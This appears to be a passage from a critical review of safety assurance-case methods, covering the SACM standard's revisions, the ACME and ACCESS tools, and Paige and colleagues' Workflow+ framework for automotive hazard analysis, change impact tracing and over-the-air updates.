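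This is encouraging but weak evidence. Only one engineer used each method, so nobody can separate the effect of the tool from the effect of the person. The fourth step officially includes modelling the system's behaviour, yet the ACME user finished it in one minute. That seems possible only if most of the models and rules already existed, and the authors do not say whether they did. They also did not ask independent reviewers whether the three resulting cases were equally good. They concluded that ACCESS improves efficiency, but the trial supports the narrower conclusion that automatic checks can be very quick once somebody has set them up.

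Size was a smaller problem. ACME evaluated the largest real collection of models, with 5,689 elements, in 4.1 seconds. When the team duplicated the models to make larger collections, ACME began to struggle at 5.7 million elements and ran out of memory at about 569 million, because it has to load each model completely. In 2016, Wei, Kolovos, Paige and others had published a way to load only part of such a model. Speed may matter more at runtime. Even the smallest collection, with 109 elements, took about 0.1 seconds, twice the interval between runtime checks, so those checks can probably cover only a small part of a case.

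### What later versions fixed

The first limit to be addressed was SACM's lack of symbols. Selviandro and colleagues designed a notation, which the OMG included in version 2.1 in April 2020. Claims are rectangles, as in GSN, with a cross through a defeated claim and three dots below one that needs support. The designers blamed SACM's slow uptake largely on the lack of a notation, but they were still testing whether the symbols helped people. Yan and colleagues wrote in 2021 that SACM was still little used in industry. In 2024, ACME still used GSN, and support for SACM's own notation was planned.

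References to outside files have taken longer to standardise. Wei and colleagues count the link from evidence to artefact among SACM's advantages, but the standard did not specify how to point to a design model or to one element inside it. In 2019 they suggested adding a property called "URI" containing the file's location, but another tool might use a different property and be unable to follow the link. A task-force draft for version 2.4, OMG's *Transformation from SACM 2.3 to SACM 2.4*, adds one standard field for the address of an external document and another for a part within it. The draft also turns ImplementationConstraints into general constraints that can apply to anything in the model.

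Tools still used different GSN metamodels, and their support for SACM went out of date when version 2 replaced version 1. The makers of one commercial tool, ASCE, said it supported version 2, but Wei and colleagues found that the published mapping still used version 1 elements. The club's mapping gives tool builders a common reference. Another draft for 2.4, OMG's *Mappings from existing industrial notations for assurance cases*, would put mappings for the two most popular notations into the standard's annex, which previously only linked to other websites.

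No revision of the format can make an argument convincing, and Wei and colleagues say that ACME does not guarantee this. Hawkins, who co-wrote both the 2015 paper and the 2019 explanation of SACM, argues in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* that a better process would improve safety cases more than new notations and tools. His concerns include confirmation bias and engineers who write the case after the fact. ACCESS addresses the second problem by having engineers build the case alongside the system, but its automatic rules check only what the people who wrote them thought to test.

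### The current standard and version 2.4

Version 2.3, from October 2023, is the current formal version of SACM and the one tool builders should follow. The OMG published a beta of version 2.4 in September 2026, for information only.

The task force wants version 2.4 to be simpler and easier to use inside other modelling tools, according to OMG's *Structured Assurance Case Metamodel 2.4 RTF Agenda* (2026). Its drafts replace the separate kinds of binding with one, and reduce the six statuses of a claim to three: asserted, assumed and axiomatic. Authors would record defeat and missing support separately, and for many more kinds of element. The drafts also propose weights for the strength of a link, and a way to store conflicting assessments of the same case, for example from a supplier and a regulator.

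The task force describes the conversion from 2.3 as fairly straightforward, but existing tools will need changes to read and write the new format. Contributors to the beta include the University of York, Carnegie Mellon University, MITRE and several modelling companies, but not McMaster University.

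## Paige's work on Workflow+ at McMaster, 2020 to 2026

Paige's colleagues at McMaster developed Workflow+, a framework that uses its own metamodel instead of SACM. The metamodel describes the tasks engineers carry out in the safety process, the data each task uses and produces, and the reviews of the results. The assurance argument follows from the rules the process must satisfy. *Assurance via Workflow+ Modelling and Conformance* (Diskin, Annable and colleagues, 2019) sets out the theory. Paige was not a co-author of that paper, but he has since co-written others that apply and extend the theory.

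### Why model the process

Carmakers usually modify last year's design instead of starting again. In *Model-Driven Safety of Autonomous Vehicles*, a paper Paige co-wrote for a 2020 conference, Annable, Bayzat and colleagues (2022) want carmakers to be able to reuse last year's safety argument too. They think autonomy makes this more urgent. Today the driver can often take over when a driver-assistance feature fails, but nobody can in a fully autonomous car, so the car itself has to be much safer.

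Their first main complaint about GSN is that the notation gives authors no guidance on structuring an argument, so the result depends on patterns and personal experience. Their second is that GSN's arrows leave out many relationships in the underlying data. For example, a reader may have to work out from the wording which severity rating belongs to which hazard. If the design changes, a program that follows only the arrows will miss any affected claim that no arrow connects to the change.

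In the press example, a pattern starts from the finished list of hazards and makes a claim about each one. A Workflow+ model would also include the task of compiling that list, the design information the analysts used, and the review of their work.

The 2015 weaving model already linked GSN arguments to design data. Annable and colleagues cite the 2015 paper, but expect Workflow+ to scale better and be more suitable for change impact analysis. They do not test either expectation against the York tool. They also accept that Workflow+ takes substantial modelling effort, but expect companies to use each model often enough to justify it.

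### From process to argument

Work with Workflow+ has three stages. Before development, experts write a metamodel of the required tasks, data and constraints. The project team then carries out the tasks and records what it did as an instance of the metamodel. Finally, a program checks the record against the constraints to determine whether the claims that depend on them hold.

*Interface Contracts for Workflow+ Models* (Paige, Polack and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a simplified version of hazard identification from ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles. Analysts start from an item definition, which describes a system's functional behaviours and operating environment, and produce a set of hazards.

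For each hazard, a reviewer then sets an attribute called "atVehLvl", which records whether the hazard is at the level of the whole vehicle. In a separate review of all the hazards together, a reviewer records in "NoHazardMissing" whether the set is complete. The metamodel requires both attributes to be true.

In an invented example, a team working on automatic emergency braking lists two hazards: the car brakes hard for no reason, and the car fails to brake. The reviewer accepts both as vehicle-level hazards. The person reviewing the whole set then notices that the car could also brake too weakly, and sets NoHazardMissing to false. The claim that the team has identified all the hazards then fails until the team corrects the set and a reviewer approves it.

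Later steps work similarly. In the autonomous-vehicles paper, Annable and colleagues model the rating of a hazardous event, which is a hazard combined with a driving situation. People judge how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and how easily someone could control the event, and reviewers check each judgement. A program then looks up the Automotive Safety Integrity Level, which guides how engineers address the risk. Because the lookup is mechanical, engineers can certify the program once instead of reviewing each result.

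The argument combines structural and validity constraints to support the claim that the severity rating is correct. A program can check the structural constraints, for instance that every hazardous event has exactly one severity rating. The validity constraints include, for instance, that a reviewer has approved the rating.

Diskin and colleagues' general rule is that a step in the argument is sound if every record that satisfies the constraints before it also satisfies the constraint it adds. If all the steps are sound, any record that satisfies the original constraints also satisfies the top claim. Experts can therefore work out the argument once for the metamodel, and each project only has to check its own record.

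A reviewer's approval of a rating does not logically imply that the rating is correct. Diskin and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest review criteria strict enough that approval is hard to obtain. If a careless reviewer still approves a wrong rating, Workflow+ will produce a well-formed argument from it.

### Work with a carmaker

Annable, Chiang and colleagues presented the method at SAFECOMP, a computer safety conference, in *Generating Assurance Cases Using Workflow+ Models* (2022), and discussed an initial evaluation in practice. Their abstract gives no results and does not name the company involved, which was probably General Motors, since a 2024 talk by Paige and his colleagues describes Workflow+ as a collaboration with GM.

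At a tutorial in October 2020, *Assurance of Complex Software-Intensive Systems using WF+*, Annable, Askarpour and colleagues reported that their industrial partners had found that Workflow+ could describe their ad hoc safety processes systematically and made changes easier to trace. This is encouraging, but the developers were relaying their partners' views and gave no figures.

Paige and colleagues report that, several times, discussions with domain experts revealed that the experts and the users of Workflow+ had understood the same model differently. The argument comes from the model, so if the expert who wrote a constraint and the engineer who applies it disagree about its meaning, the automatic check can pass while the claim is false.

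Much of the other published work concerns the tools. In a master's thesis, Chiang (2021) evaluated a Workflow+ editor by using it to build a metamodel of hazard analysis and risk assessment. This shows that the editor can handle a realistic task, but it doesn't show whether safety engineers make fewer mistakes with it. *Lessons Learned Building a Tool for Workflow+* (Annable, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes building tools on the Eclipse software platform during a project with a large carmaker.

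### Contracts and missing hazards

The industrial project also revealed a limitation of Workflow+, which recorded the data that a task used and produced but not when the task could properly begin or when it was finished. A team could start combining hazards with driving situations before anyone had reviewed either list, because all the necessary data already existed.

Paige and colleagues propose interface contracts to fix this. Each contract has a precondition, which must hold before a task starts, and a postcondition, which must hold before the task counts as complete. The contracts for hazard identification are as follows.

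| Task | Can start when | Is complete when |
|---|---|---|
| Identify hazards | The item definition has at least one functional behaviour | NoHazardMissing is true |
| Review a hazard | No condition | The reviewer has recorded an answer |
| Review the whole set | Reviewers have approved every hazard | The reviewer has recorded an answer |

A review is complete whatever the answer, but hazard identification stays open until the answer is yes. The original constraints applied to the record of a finished process, whereas a program could check contracts during the work and show an engineer what is missing and where to get it. The 2022 paper illustrates the idea with this example and leaves a trial on a real project to future work.

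Contracts can also deal with some kinds of missing information. A stricter contract could prevent anyone from setting NoHazardMissing to true while a functional behaviour is unresolved, so that a team couldn't approve the hazard list before it knew what the system was supposed to do.

However, no contract can prove that the list of hazards is complete. A program can check that NoHazardMissing is true, but that value only records a reviewer's opinion. Proving it would require showing that no other hazard exists, including hazards nobody has thought of. Paige and colleagues write that checklists and brainstorming reduce this uncertainty but cannot remove it.

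They call the possibility of an unknown hazard "aleatory" uncertainty, though that term usually refers to random variation, and they call gaps that more information could fill "epistemic" uncertainty. Rushby would call both epistemic doubt.

### Tracing the effects of a change

Workflow+ links data to tasks and tasks to claims, so a program can follow the links from a changed item to the claims it may affect. Paige and colleagues implemented queries to do this in Epsilon and in MMINT, a tool for managing related models. The queries handled coarse changes, such as removing, renaming or splitting an element of the data.

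In the braking example, suppose an engineer adds a behaviour that lets the car steer around an obstacle. A cautious query might flag hazard identification, every hazard on the list, both kinds of review and all the claims based on them. The team probably needs to look for new hazards, but the severity rating for unnecessary braking may not have changed. Paige and colleagues warn that on a large model, a query could mark a very large part of the assurance case as possibly affected.

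They hope contracts will reduce these false alarms by recording which inputs a task depends on. The contract for hazard identification lists functional behaviours but not the operating environment, so a program could ignore changes to the environment. This is safe only if the contract lists everything the analysts relied on. If they also considered icy roads when they identified hazards, the program would miss a real effect.

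Annable, Askarpour and colleagues, including Paige, later demonstrated impact analysis based on these links in *Comprehensive Change Impact Analysis Applied to Advanced Automotive Systems* (2024). In a talk, *Using Workflow+ to Assure Safety of Automotive Over-the-Air Software Updates* (2024), May, Annable, Lawford and colleagues argued that detailed links help to avoid both missed effects and false alarms. They gave no rates for either, so the size of the improvement is unclear.

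### Updating cars over the air

The talk was about software updates that carmakers send over the air to customers' cars. In a workshop, a technician can inspect the car before an update, check that it worked and reverse it if something goes wrong. With an over-the-air update, software has to do all of this. A failed update could leave the driver stuck, possibly in a dangerous place.

Updates will also be more frequent, and every update creates another version of the car. Some of the code comes from suppliers who may not reveal how it works. The carmaker still has to make sure each update is compatible with the hardware in each car that receives it.

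By May 2024, Workflow+ could model individual safety processes, record their execution, and generate the part of the argument for each process. The records could be in spreadsheets or in engineering tools such as Simulink. Workflow+ did not yet include a specific approach for joining the parts of the argument into an overall argument that a system is safe. The team was considering the Overarching Properties for this. Under this scheme, engineers have to show, roughly, that they specified the right behaviour (intent), that the system has this behaviour (correctness), and that anything extra in the system is harmless (innocuity).

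The team was also still working on several features that matter for updates: support for families of related cars, grouping of data by physical component and supplier, and a semi-automatic method for generating arguments. The last suggests that people still did much of the planning and combining of arguments two years after the SAFECOMP paper on generating them. Annable and colleagues said they believed an extended Workflow+ would solve the problems of over-the-air updates, but they did not present a completed safety argument for an update.

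### Keeping system detail out of the argument

In 2015, Paige and his York co-authors complained about assurance cases that contained too little detail about the system. But in 2024, he and his McMaster colleagues reported that system details had cluttered their arguments and made them harder to reuse, even in a toy example.

Their solution is to keep the details in the evidence. The 2015 program would write separate goals for the crypto and bypass components of the cryptographic controller. Under the newer approach, a single claim could cover every trusted component, with links to the evidence for each. If an engineer added another trusted component, the evidence would grow but the argument's wording would stay the same.

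Annable and colleagues apply the same idea to tests. The plan and results of each test belong in the test documents, while the argument records that every test passed and was adequately planned. They also move assumptions, context and possible objections into smaller arguments, which connect individual pieces of evidence to the claims they directly support.

In *Principled Safety Assurance Arguments*, Annable, Lawford and colleagues (2026) develop this into principles for deciding how information about a system should enter an argument. They see two major obstacles to arguments that are sound, understandable and easy to change: unnecessary detail and the lack of a workable, systematic way to produce them. They present the principles in terms of Workflow+, but think they apply to assurance cases in general.

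In the talk, Annable and colleagues said that nothing is lost because readers can follow the links to the details, but this is true only for readers who use the tool. A regulator reading a printed argument would see that every test was adequately planned, but not which test had only just met the standard. The approach should make arguments shorter and easier to reuse, but it makes reviewers more dependent on the links.

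### Does GSN break its promises?

In their 2019 paper, Diskin and colleagues concluded that GSN "does not fulfil its promises". They based this on an example from the GSN standard, a control system with three hazards and two protection systems. One branch of the argument claims that engineers have eliminated or reduced all the identified hazards. The other concerns the development of the protection systems.

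Paige and his colleagues found that the standard had the assumption that all hazards have been identified in the wrong place. It was attached to the branch about identified hazards, which does not need it. The assumption is needed higher up, to get from "we have dealt with the hazards we identified" to "the system is safe".

Analysts also need information about the protection systems in one branch to calculate the probabilities of hazards in the other, although the two branches look independent. A single reference to a fault tree analysis supports the claims about two hazards, although analysts would do a separate analysis for each and might get only one right.

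Diskin and colleagues argue from this that GSN cases imitate logical proof and give readers false confidence. But the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group does not promise proof. It says GSN's main benefit is better understanding among developers, assessors and regulators, which can lead to better debate. It uses the same example to show how a reader might question whether engineers had developed each protection system to a strict enough level.

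By that measure, Diskin and colleagues used GSN as its authors intended, by reading the diagram and finding faults in it. Their best evidence against GSN is that, by their account, nobody noticed the misplaced assumption in the standard for eight years. The Safety Critical Systems Club's *What is the Goal Structuring Notation (GSN)?* states that companies using GSN have reached agreement faster, but gives no figures. Diskin and colleagues likewise did not test whether GSN makes readers overconfident.

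Their example shows that GSN omits links between data and tasks that a program needs to trace changes. That is a good reason to add such links, as the weaving model and SACM do in different ways, but it is not evidence that GSN fails as a way to present arguments. Paige and his co-authors were more generous in the autonomous-vehicles paper. They repeated the charge of false confidence, but called GSN intuitive and said it makes developers think seriously about what they must demonstrate. They also treat a GSN-like diagram as one useful view of a Workflow+ model.

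Workflow+ leaves a deeper problem unsolved, which is how to justify the claim that a process will produce a safe system if people follow it properly. Diskin and colleagues acknowledge that their formal derivation does not justify this claim. They propose comparing each company's process with a model of the relevant standards and expert knowledge, but leave the exact definition of that comparison for future work.

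### Paige on autonomy and AI

Paige's published remarks on autonomy come from co-authored papers and concern car safety. Besides the argument about fully autonomous vehicles, he and his co-authors wrote in 2022 that self-driving cars typically have accidents because they meet situations their designers had not foreseen. They gave this as an example of uncertainty about the operating environment and did not analyse accident data. In 2023, Annable and colleagues wrote that ensuring safety takes carmakers more and more effort as they release more advanced autonomous features.

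The 2024 talk is about software updates in general and does not mention AI. Paige's engineering papers are not evidence of his views on the wider risks of AI.
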